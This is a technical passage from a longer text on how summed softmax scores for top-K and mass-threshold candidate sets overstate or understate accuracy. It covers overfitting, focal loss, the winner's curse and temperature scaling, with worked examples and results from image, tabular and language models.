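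Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) give more direct evidence in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They tracked a 50-layer network through 350 passes over CIFAR-10. After pass 150, the test loss and the calibration error both rose. The loss on correctly classified test images was still falling, so the misclassified ones accounted for the entire rise in loss. By pass 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but the next 50 passes still moved more of those images into the highest range of scores. They also isolated the effect of weight size, using a classifier with only two weights. Two loss functions led to the same decision boundary, but the log loss produced much larger weights, and nearly all of that model's mistakes had a score above 0.9.

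Calibration also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that decides each change to the weights during training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks with several optimisers. With the Muon optimiser, the true label's logit exceeded the others by an unusually large margin on the training images. Calibration error fell almost to zero on those images but stayed high on test images. In a separate comparison using a 20-layer network and log loss throughout, calibration error on test data ranged from 0.020 to 0.081 depending on the optimiser. These are small vision tasks, and accuracy also varied between optimisers, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

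### Overconfidence without a perfect fit

A network can become overconfident without memorising its training examples. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves with different centres. The paper compares the classifier's confidence level, which is the length of its weight vector, with its expertise level, which measures how well the vector's direction matches the best possible one. Calibration is exact when the two levels are equal, but nothing in training forces them to be. If the expertise level is only 0.8 times the confidence level, every logit is too large by the same proportion, and a score of 0.90 should be 0.85.

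Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights can give scores that are too high even when the data come from a logistic model. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that this happens at every score between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 100 weights and 2,000 examples, the excess was visible across the whole reliability diagram. It arises because random errors in the estimated weights make the weight vector longer without improving its direction. The proof assumes two labels, normally distributed inputs, and a number of weights that grows with the number of examples. If the number of weights stays fixed, classical statistics predicts that the scores are about equally likely to be too high or too low. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement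 for the logistic curve that makes some scores too low.

### What pushes scores down

Softmax scores are too high largely because the logits are too large, so anything that restrains the logits helps. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is the oldest method. Guo and colleagues found that increasing it kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Stopping training early also helps, but when Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point with the lowest calibration error for a network trained on log loss, its test error was significantly higher.

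Label smoothing lowers the true label's target score below 1. Mukhoti and colleagues set it to 0.95 and divided the remaining 0.05 equally among the other labels. With 100 labels, the loss is lowest when the true label's logit exceeds each of the others by about 7.5, and a larger gap raises it. If a network matched these targets exactly, its five highest scores would sum to 0.952 on every input. If its top five labels contained the answer 99% of the time, that sum would be almost four percentage points too low.

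Focal loss, the method that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend, multiplies the log loss by (1 − p_y) raised to a chosen power. With a power of 3, an example whose true label already scores 0.9 produces a gradient on the last layer's weights that is only 0.4% as large as under plain log loss. To compare the methods, they took eleven combinations of network and dataset and found the number T that gave the lowest calibration error when all logits were divided by it. Under log loss, T was between 1.4 and 3.4, so all eleven networks had logits that were too large. Under label smoothing, T was between 0.7 and 1.2, and four networks had a T below 1, which means their logits were too small. On a set of film reviews, focal loss with a power of 3 made the logits far too small. The best T was 0.5, and the calibration error before dividing by T was 16%, compared with 7% for log loss.

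The strength of a restraint can thus determine whether the scores are too high or too low. *LiST* (2026) varies a limit on how quickly the logits may change as the input changes. A very tight limit forces the logits towards zero, which makes the scores nearly equal and therefore too low. A loose limit has no effect, so the usual overconfidence remains. On the paper's datasets, calibration error had a single minimum between these two extremes.

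More training data has a similar effect, because it narrows the gap between the training loss and the loss on fresh inputs. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why several newer networks are better calibrated than those of 2017, which had fitted small datasets completely. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watch accuracy and often keep training after the loss starts to rise.

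Some recent image networks give scores that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs with 1,000 labels. The cause could be the networks' design, their pretraining on larger collections, or the heavy regularisation and altered images used in training, and the study did not separate these. One result favours training over design. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs, these networks' calibration error fell as their accuracy dropped, because their scores had been too low to begin with. After they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on a much smaller set of skin images, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy and raised calibration error, as it does in older networks.

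## How picking the highest scores adds a further upward bias

Even a network whose scores are right on average can overstate the chance that a candidate set contains the true answer. A label enters the set because its score is high, and a score can be high because the label is likely or because the network overestimates it. The set therefore contains a disproportionate share of overestimated labels. Economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an object that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bid usually comes from one that overestimated its value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, for the same reason, people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

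### Why the sum is too high on average

For a given input, label j has true probability q_j, and the network gives it a score p_j = q_j + e_j, where e_j is an error. The errors vary between training runs because each run starts from different random weights and may use different examples. We assume that each label's error averages zero over these runs.

Let C be the set of K labels with the highest scores, and B the set of K labels with the highest true probabilities. C can change from run to run, but B can't, because it depends only on the truth. The proof has three steps:

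1. In every run, the scores in C add up to at least as much as the scores in B, because no set of K labels has a higher total score than C.
2. Over many runs, the total score of B averages its true probability, because B always contains the same labels and their errors average zero.
3. In every run, the true probability of B is at least that of C, because no set of K labels has a higher true probability than B.

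Together,

$$E\Bigl[\sum_{j \in C} p_j\Bigr] \;\ge\; E\Bigl[\sum_{j \in B} p_j\Bigr] \;=\; \sum_{j \in B} q_j \;\ge\; E\Bigl[\sum_{j \in C} q_j\Bigr]$$

The left side is the average claimed inclusion probability. The right side is the actual one, since the true answer to a new input doesn't depend on the errors of a training run. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this argument for the case where a single option is chosen. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, normally distributed or equally large. But step 2 would fail for C, because the errors affect which labels C contains.

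The two inequalities correspond to two separate losses. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes them for companies that test several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. The winner's estimate exceeds, on average, the true value of the best treatment. The company also loses value whenever the winner is not the best treatment, a loss the paper calls regret. For a candidate set, regret is the inclusion probability lost when errors put the wrong labels in the set. If the errors never change which labels are in the top K, neither loss arises and the sum is right on average.

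### Four equally likely labels

Suppose four labels each have a true probability of 0.25, and every training run gives them the scores 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 in random order. Each label's score averages 0.25 over many runs, as the proof requires.

| K | Claimed inclusion probability | Actual inclusion probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
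| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All sets of the same size are equally good here, so there is no regret. The whole gap comes from choosing labels by their errors.

The gap is zero when the set includes every label, as it does at K = 4. The scores and the true probabilities both add up to 1, so the errors on all m labels add up to zero in every run. Any excess inside the set therefore equals the shortfall outside it. At K = 3, the one label left out scores 0.15, which is 0.10 below its true probability, so the set's total is 0.10 too high.

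The largest error tends to grow with the number of labels. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Negative correlation between the errors should increase this bias, and softmax errors are negatively correlated because they must add up to zero. With two labels, one error is the opposite of the other, which raises the bias from 0.56 to 0.80. With ten labels, it rises only from 1.54 to 1.62. If those ten labels are equally likely, the sum of the top K scores is too high by 3.4 standard deviations at K = 3, 3.9 at K = 5 and 1.6 at K = 9.

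The bias is largest when the labels are equally likely, and it shrinks as their true probabilities move apart. For a candidate set, only the gap between the least likely label inside the set and the most likely label outside it matters. Suppose three labels have a true probability of 0.30 each, two have 0.05 each, and every error is smaller than 0.10. The errors can reorder the three likely labels, so the top score is too high on average. But they can't lift either unlikely label into the top three, so the sum of the top three scores has no bias.

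The proof doesn't cover mass-threshold sets, because score errors also affect how many labels the set contains. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the target is 0.75. Half of the training runs give scores of 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03, and the rest give 0.64, 0.19 and 0.17, so the errors again average zero. In the first half, the rule keeps one label, whose claimed probability is 0.76 and true probability is 0.70. In the other half, it keeps two labels, whose combined claimed probability is 0.83 and true probability is 0.90. On average, the claimed probability is half a percentage point too low. This example is contrived, and in the four-label example a mass-threshold rule with a target of 0.70 always picks two labels and overstates their combined probability by 0.20.

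### Unbiased scores are not calibrated scores

The proof starts from the true probabilities and assumes that the scores scatter evenly around them. Calibration starts from the scores and requires the true probabilities to average out to them. For one label with score p and true probability q, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Unbiased:} \quad & E[\,p \mid q\,] = q \\
\text{Calibrated:} \quad & E[\,q \mid p\,] = p
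\end{aligned}
$$

A label's scores can meet both conditions only if they are exact. If they are unbiased, the average of pq equals the average of q². If they are calibrated, it equals the average of p². With both,

$$E\bigl[(p - q)^2\bigr] = E[p^2] - 2E[pq] + E[q^2] = 0$$

Scores with unbiased errors are therefore miscalibrated. The errors spread the scores more widely than the true probabilities, so high scores tend to be too high and low scores too low, as in the logistic regression that Bai and colleagues studied.

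A fully calibrated network has no winner's curse on average, because its top-K sums match how often the top K labels contain the answer, for every K. The four-label example shows how this is possible if the network also gives the same four scores to a second, equally common kind of input, for which two labels have a true probability of 0.45 each and two have 0.05 each. On this second kind, the network always gives the higher scores to the likelier pair. Over both kinds of input, labels with a score of 0.35 are right 35% of the time and labels with a score of 0.15 are right 15% of the time, so the scores are calibrated. The top two scores sum to 0.70, and the top two labels contain the answer for 50% of the first kind of input and 90% of the second, which averages 70%.

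The claimed probability is still 0.20 too high for the original inputs, but it is 0.20 too low for the new ones. For the new inputs, the network scores the likely labels at 0.35 in every run, well below their true probability, so its errors don't average to zero and the proof no longer applies. Calibrated scores are closer together than the true probabilities, by just enough to offset the effect of selection.

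Statisticians call this pulling together "shrinkage." *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much shrinkage is needed when a system measures several proposed changes to itself and keeps the best. If 60% of the variance in the measurements is real and 40% is noise, a winner with a measured lead of 10 points over the average has a true lead of only 6. The overstatement, 4 points here, is the measured lead multiplied by the share of noise.

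Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage. The decision-maker states in advance how the true values are likely to be distributed, combines this with the estimates, and uses the resulting averages both to choose and to predict. Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker would get these distributions. Someone with a classifier can more easily use calibration data to measure how often sets with a given total contain the answer. A correction fitted to those totals removes the excess from both selection and overfitting, without the need to estimate each separately. Subtracting a further allowance for the winner's curse would make the claimed probabilities too low.

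Averaging several networks reduces the noise in their scores, but it can worsen calibration. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, averaged the scores of 30 networks on each of three image datasets. On all three, the averaged predictions were less confident than those of the individual networks, which helps if those networks are overconfident. For two labels, they also show that averaging calibrated networks gives scores that are too cautious, unless the networks all agree. The average has less noise than each network, so the shrinkage that suited each network is too strong for it. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend correcting the scores after averaging.

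### The top of a recommendation list

Advertising systems predict how likely a user is to click on each ad and enter the ads with the highest predictions in an auction. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) estimate how much to shrink these predictions without using labels from the new ads. They train the same model twice and measure how much its logits differ between the runs. They then move every logit towards the average, which doesn't change the ranking. If the differences between runs account for a tenth of the variance in the logits, each logit moves a tenth of the way.

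In a simulation, a logistic regression with 20 weights was fitted to 3,000 examples. On new data, its highest 2% of predictions were 8.55% too high relative to the true rate, and shrinkage cut this excess to 0.06%. For a neural network trained on real advertising data, shrinkage turned a 3.23% excess into a 0.44% shortfall. Both experiments deliberately used test data with a lower click rate than the training data, so selection may not explain all of the original excess.

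Comparing training runs also can't detect an error that every run shares. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that changes very little between training sets because it is trained with a penalty on large weights. The model still predicts a gain from the decisions chosen with it when the true gain is zero.

Sato (2024), in *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, found that predictions for items at the top of a list can be too high or too low. He used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users saw all 3,327 items, to check predictions for items a recommender would never have shown. He trained recommenders on 60% of the data, fitted a curve on another 20% to turn their scores into probabilities, and tested the result on the rest. For one neural recommender, the expected calibration error was 0.001 over all items but 0.070 over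 the items at the top of each user's list, where it overestimated the high probabilities and underestimated the middling ones.

Most items had predictions below 0.1, so they dominated the overall figure. Errors also cancelled between listed and unlisted items with the same prediction. Suppose 1,000 items have a prediction of 0.50, and users like 60 of the 100 that are listed and 440 of the 900 that aren't. Users like half of the 1,000 overall, so 0.50 looks perfectly calibrated, yet it is 10 points too low for the listed items. The winner's curse alone would not produce this underestimate. An item's rank carries information that its score lacks, and a curve fitted to all items does not account for rank.

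Sato fitted separate curves for ranks 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on, using only the top 20 items and giving more weight to higher ranks. Over ten random splits of the data, this reduced the average error on the top 20 from 0.089 to 0.016 for the same recommender and type of curve. Fan and colleagues' shrinkage method raised the error to 0.139, probably because it lowered predictions that were already too low. On a set of film ratings from one to five stars, curves fitted to all films raised one recommender's top-20 error from 0.075 to 0.177 stars, while Sato's method reduced it to 0.026.

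These results apply only partly to classifiers. A user can like several items, so the predictions for a list add up to the expected number of liked items, not the chance that the list contains a single right answer. In both cases, though, calibration data should go through the same selection as the scores that people will use. Somani and Joshi (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, did this in an advertising system at Microsoft by recalibrating scores at the stage where the system uses them to make decisions. In a live test in two regions, the calibration error at that stage fell by 60% to 80%.

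### Choosing and scoring with the same sample

The winner's curse also affects confidence estimates that don't use softmax scores. One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, choose the most common answer, and report how often it came up. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If it is asked twice, its answers match half the time, giving a frequency of 1, and differ half the time, giving a frequency of 0.5. The reported confidence therefore averages 0.75, although each answer has a probability of only 0.5. With 50 samples, it still averages 0.556.

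Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by using one half of the sample to choose the answer and the other half to measure its frequency. The measured frequency is then unbiased for the chosen answer, and would average 0.50 in the example. It can still fall short of the probability of the model's most likely answer because the first half sometimes picks the runner-up, and this shortfall is the regret from the proof.

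A classifier could do the same with two networks, one to choose the candidate set and another to score it. In the four-label example, the second network's scores for the chosen pair would sum to 0.50 on average. Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for advertising because it doubles the computation for every prediction. Using two networks also doesn't remove any overconfidence they share. In simulated treatment experiments, Berman and colleagues found that a related method, in which the two parts of the data swap roles, corrected the bias best when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was better when they differed widely.

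Wang and colleagues tested five commercial language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of factual and expert-level questions. They drew 50 answers per question and had another model group them by meaning. They compared the frequency in the full sample with the frequency from splits of 25 and 25, averaged over ten random splits. Splitting lowered the calibration error by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The reduction was larger, about 5 points, on questions where the two most common answers were nearly tied, as the theory predicts.

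Even with split samples, the calibration error ranged from 17 to 67 points. Most of this error is unrelated to selection, because the frequency measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer had an average frequency of 0.835, but only 48% of its answers were correct. Splitting the sample lowered that calibration error from 35.3 to 34.5 points.

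## How large the overstatement is in image and tabular classifiers

Overfitting and selection both tend to make top-K sums too high, but the size of each effect varies, and anything that restrains the logits can make the sums too low instead. The error therefore has to be measured. Most calibration studies measure only the top score, so direct figures for K above 1 are scarce, and the best-known ones describe older networks.

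### The top two labels in older image networks

Gupta and colleagues tested 13 combinations of network and image dataset. CIFAR-10 has 10 labels, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000. The test sets held between 10,000 and about 26,000 images. For each network they computed the KS error of the top score, of the second score on its own, and of the sum of the two. These are some of the results before any correction, in percentage points:

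| Dataset | Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top score | Second score | Top-two sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.6% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 92.4% | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 72.7% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 71.5% | 18.5 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 70.0% | 21.2 | 5.8 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 33.6% | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
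| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 76.2% | 6.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

A KS error has no sign, so the table alone doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Gupta and colleagues say the DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 substantially overestimates the chance that its top label is right, and they attribute the tiny scores of the third and later labels to overconfidence in the top one. Within each network, the errors are also almost all in the same direction. If overestimates and underestimates had cancelled out, the KS error would be well below the ECE, but for the top score the two differ by at most 0.15 points in all 13 cases.

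The direction for the top-two sum then follows by arithmetic. Its average error is the error of the top score plus the error of the second, each with its sign. The top score has the larger error in every case, so the sum is too high whichever way the second score errs. The sizes also show which way that is. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, 18.5 minus 4.7 is 13.8, close to the measured 14.3, whereas adding them would give 23.2. The second score is therefore too low, and it offsets part of the excess in the first. The same holds for 12 of the 13 networks. (One caption in the paper calls the second scores of the DenseNet-40 overestimates as well, in the same words as the caption for the top score. Its top-two error would then be about 8.8 points, not 2.3.)

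The exception is LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100, whose second score is also too high. Its overstatement grows from 12.1 points at K = 1 to 14.7 at K = 2. Oversized logits can produce both patterns. If a network multiplies all its logits by b, the score of label j changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_j}{db} = p_j\,(z_j - \bar z)$$

where z̄ is the average of the original logits, weighted by the current scores. The top label never loses. The second label gains only if its logit is above this average, and when the top score is large, the average lies close to the top logit and the second label loses. Doubling the logits in two of the earlier five-label examples shows the difference:

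| Original scores | Rise in top score | Rise in top-two sum | Rise in top-three sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.115 |

LeNet-5 resembles the second row. It is right only a third of the time on CIFAR-100, and its top score averages about 0.46, which leaves more than half of the probability for the other 99 labels. A weak network on a hard task can therefore overstate its top-K accuracy the most at some K above 1.

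For the stronger networks, how much the error falls from K = 1 to K = 2 seems to depend mostly on the number of labels. On CIFAR-10, the four deep networks had a top-2 error 35% to 41% as large as their top-1 error. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was 74% to 78% as large. With ten labels, the second choice is usually right when the first is wrong, so top-2 confidence has little room to overstate accuracy. The DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 had errors of 5.5, 2.3 and 1.0 points for K = 1, 2 and 3.

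Someone who relies on a candidate set cares about how often it misses the answer, and a gap of two points can be large relative to that rate. The DenseNet-40's top score averaged about 0.98 on CIFAR-10, so its top-two sums implied that the pair would miss at most 2.1% of the time. The true miss rate was 2.3 points higher, more than double the implied rate. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the sums implied a miss rate of at most 10%, and the pair missed at least 2.4 times as often as implied.

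### Mass-threshold sets on ImageNet

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the other kind of set. They took nine standard pretrained ImageNet networks and drew 100 random splits, each with 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. They first corrected the scores by temperature scaling, then built mass-threshold sets with the randomised rule, whose claimed inclusion probability averages exactly the target. Any shortfall in coverage is therefore an overstatement of the same size. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs with the same labels, using splits of 5,000 and 5,000. The ranges over the nine networks were:

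| Dataset | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.5% to 89.6% | 93.7% to 94.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% to 89.7% | 93.7% to 94.4% |

All 36 results are below their target. On ImageNet, chance would move a single split by only about 0.2 points, and the shortfall is too consistent to be explained by chance. The shortfall is about the same number of points at both targets, so it matters more at the stricter one, where a miss rate of 6.3% is a quarter more than the 5% the user asked for.

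The shortfall is small because temperature scaling had already removed most of the error. It chooses the temperature T that minimises the log loss on calibration data. If a network's only fault were that its logits were all too large or all too small by the same factor, dividing them by the right T would correct every top-K sum. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore measured the error that no single T can remove.

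For the same reason, readers can infer almost nothing about the raw scores from the figures, not even the direction of their error. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) describes a ResNet-50 whose raw top scores on ImageNet were far too low and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, whose scores were slightly too low. After temperature scaling, both were slightly overconfident. A network that covers 89% at a 90% target after scaling could therefore have had raw scores that were too high or too low.

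Part of the remaining overstatement may come from the long tail of unlikely labels. The three networks with the largest mass-threshold sets, averaging 17, 29 and 75 labels, also had the three lowest coverages on ImageNet at the 90% target, from 88.5% to 89.1%. The other six averaged 10 to 16 labels and covered 89.4% to 89.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that chance largely determines the order of labels far down the list. Picking the highest of several hundred noisy scores would inflate the sum of those picked, an effect called the winner's curse. Nine networks are too few to establish this, and other faults of the same networks could explain the pattern.

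The ImageNet-V2 results show that the overstatement left after calibration stays small on harder images when the calibration data match them. The networks' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2, yet coverage hardly changed. The calibration images also came from ImageNet-V2, so the fitted temperatures already reflected the harder photographs. The experiment therefore does not test whether a temperature fitted on one collection works on another.

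### Newer image networks

The 2024 study also reports the raw ECE of the top score for several families of ImageNet networks:

| Family | ECE in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ResNet | 15.3 |
| EfficientNet | 15.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 16.5 |
| ViT | 4.4 |
| Swin | 5.9 |
| CLIP | 2.0 |

The ResNet figure is more than twice the 6.5 points that Gupta and colleagues found for their ResNet-152, and most of the errors are now in the opposite direction. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* describes its ImageNet networks as mostly underconfident, as Hekler and coauthors also found. Some ResNets are overconfident and others are underconfident, so a network's design alone is not enough to predict whether its confidence will be too high or too low.

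ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. Their calibration errors were smaller than those of the convolutional families, but their ECE of 4 to 6 points was about as large as that of the old ImageNet networks, which erred in the opposite direction. CLIP is an image-text model that compares a picture with a written description of each label and chooses the closest match. Its ECE was 2.0 points on ImageNet, 5.0 on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 on CIFAR-100. These figures don't show whether CLIP was overconfident or underconfident, but they do show that a model's calibration can differ from task to task.

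These numbers all concern the top score. Their implications for larger sets depend on which labels received the missing score. If the logits are simply too small, every top-K sum is too low, because shrinking the logits lowers them all. Label smoothing instead spreads a fixed share of the score over all labels. In the earlier example with 100 labels, going from the top five to the top ten would add less than 0.003 to the sum. Overconfidence has to fade as K grows and the set includes the true answer in nearly every case, but underconfidence from label smoothing can persist until the set holds most of the labels.

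### Top-K errors with tabular foundation models

More recent top-K measurements come from work on tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model in advance on a great many tables. It then takes a new table of labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of further rows in one pass, with no change to its weights. TabPFN, one of the best known, learned from artificial tables. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, tested it on rows that describe images, texts and sound recordings. A pretrained network turned each item into a list of numbers, which the researchers then compressed to at most 96. In the setting below there were ten labels, with 100 labelled examples for each. The figures are the ECE of the top-K sum in percentage points, averaged over combinations of dataset and pretrained network, without any added correction:

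| Method | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 6.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 8.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

For the first three methods, the error shrinks steadily as K grows, as it did for the DenseNet-40. TabPFN has the smallest error at every K. Its true error is probably smaller still, since each test used at most 1,000 inputs and chance alone produces some ECE in a sample that small.

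In the nearest-neighbours row, unlike the others, the error at K = 5 must be overstatement. This method finds the five labelled examples most similar to the input and divides a total score of 1 among their labels, giving more to the closer ones. Every other label gets exactly zero. Five neighbours can have at most five different labels, so the top five scores always add up to 1. The error of 3.8 points therefore means that the true answer was missing from the top five 3.8% of the time. Nearest neighbours has no softmax, but a network with very large logits gives nearly the same result, with almost all the score on a few labels. The nearest-neighbours error was close to TabPFN's at K = 1 but more than seven times as large at K = 5, so the error for the top score was a poor guide to the error for the set.

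Logistic regression's confidence is most likely too high, given the theorem of Bai and coauthors about models with many weights and few examples. In ten-label tasks, its top-1 ECE averaged 8.9 points with 5 or 20 examples per label and 2.2 points with 400 or 1,000, which is consistent with overconfidence. The second average excludes the smaller datasets, however, so sample size may not explain the whole difference.

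TabPFN's low error plausibly comes from its training. The training loss is computed on rows whose labels the model has not seen, across many artificial tables, so logits that are too large raise the loss instead of lowering it. This protection extends to real data only as far as the real data resemble the artificial tables. Zhang and colleagues present their own explanation of the transfer as an interpretation, which they did not test.

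Seven other models of this kind, including four versions of TabPFN, had similar top-1 ECEs in the same setting, from 1.9 to 4.5 points. TabPFN v2, the oldest, had the highest error, and TabDPT and TabICL v2 had the lowest. The models also had lower top-K errors than the three classical methods at almost every K up to 5. These results are for compressed descriptions of pictures, text and sound, so calibration could differ on ordinary tables, such as patient records.

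### Scores that are far too low

Zhang and colleagues also found extreme underconfidence in CLAP, a pretrained audio network, after fine-tuning it to recognise spoken digits with 50 recordings of each digit. The fine-tuned network was right 98% of the time, but it never gave any digit a score above 0.25. Its ECE was 79.5 points.

They traced this to three ordinary choices. The audio network scales its output vectors to a fixed length, so only the weights of the final layer can make the logits large. The learning rate for that layer was low, so its weights grew slowly. Training stopped when validation accuracy stopped improving, while the logits were still small. Lighter fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices and the final layer, gave an ECE of 37.6 points at the same accuracy.

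The top-K sums must also have been far too low. With an ECE of 79.5 points and 98% accuracy, the top score averaged about 0.19. The second and third scores cannot exceed the first, so the top three summed to at most 0.57 on average. They contained the right digit at least 98% of the time, so their sum understated that chance by more than 40 points. A mass-threshold set with a 90% target would typically have needed five or more of the ten digits, although the top digit alone was nearly always correct.

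The text classifier SetFit's top scores on MASSIVE understated its accuracy. They clustered between 0.15 and 0.65, while its accuracy was above 90%. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* used SetFit to sort requests to a personal assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. The study trained a small pretrained sentence model to separate the intents with eight examples of each, then added a final classifying layer. The MASSIVE test covered 1,102 requests and eight intents.

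For K = 2, if the ECE of 51.5 points means that the top scores are too low by that much on average, then the sum of the top two scores is also too low. It would be at least 3 points too low on average even if the second score always equalled the first. The real shortfall is probably much larger, because the remaining probability is split among the other seven labels.

On a second collection, NyayaBench v2, with 280 requests and 20 intents, the ECE was 0.423. The paper describes both collections as having accuracy above 90%, but it also reports a 44% error rate on NyayaBench, so that description can be true only of MASSIVE. The scores on NyayaBench must still have been mostly too low, because overconfidence could produce an ECE of 0.423 at 56% accuracy only if the top score averaged 0.98, far outside the reported range. Two larger collections in the same paper use simulated scores, so they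 are not evidence about real networks.

### When to expect each direction

A top-K sum is most likely to be too high when a network trained with plain log loss fits nearly all its training examples but still misclassifies many new inputs. The ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 meets both conditions. A larger K usually reduces the excess, quickly with ten labels and slowly with a hundred or more. Methods that score most labels at or near zero are also likely to overstate, and a larger K may not correct this.

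The summed softmax probabilities of a candidate set are likely to be too low after label smoothing or other strong restraints on the logits, or when training was short, used few examples, or stopped as soon as accuracy levelled off. A recent ImageNet network straight from a public library is more likely to be underconfident than overconfident. After temperature scaling, the sum for a mass-threshold set will probably be about one percentage point too high on data like the calibration data, whatever the raw scores looked like.

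The two errors also have very different limits. The average overstatement can't exceed the set's miss rate, as with the Google Health skin network. The limit on understatement is much looser, because a top-K sum can be as low as K/m, its value when all m labels have equal scores:

$$P(Y \in C_K) - E[S_K] \;\le\; P(Y \in C_K) - \frac{K}{m}$$

For the spoken digits at K = 3, the average sum could have been at most 2 points too high, but up to 70 points too low. An accurate classifier has much more room to understate than to overstate, and the largest errors in this section are understatements. The overstatements are smaller in points but more dangerous to rely on, because the user has no reason to expect the resulting misses.

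## Recalibrating the scores

An analyst with calibration data can adjust all the softmax scores and add up the top K again, or keep the scores and correct only the sum. Adjusting the scores gives a new claimed inclusion probability for every K at once. Correcting the sum directly adjusts the number the user will read, but the analyst has to repeat the correction for each K.

### Temperature scaling

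Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T before the softmax:

$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_m/T}}$$

A T above 1 brings the scores closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. Guo and colleagues choose T as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the calibration data and store each example's logits and true label.
2. For a trial value of T, divide the logits by T, apply the softmax and average the log loss over the examples.
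3. Adjust T until this average is as low as possible.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

The third step takes about ten iterations, or a fraction of a second, and doesn't change the network's weights. During training, larger logits kept lowering the loss because the network classified nearly every example correctly. On calibration data it makes mistakes, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply, so the loss is lowest at a moderate T.

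Suppose the best T for the network in the five-label example is 1.5:

| Label | Logit | Logit divided by 1.5 | e to that power | Old score | New score | New running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.15 | 2.10 | 8.17 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B | 1.61 | 1.07 | 2.93 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

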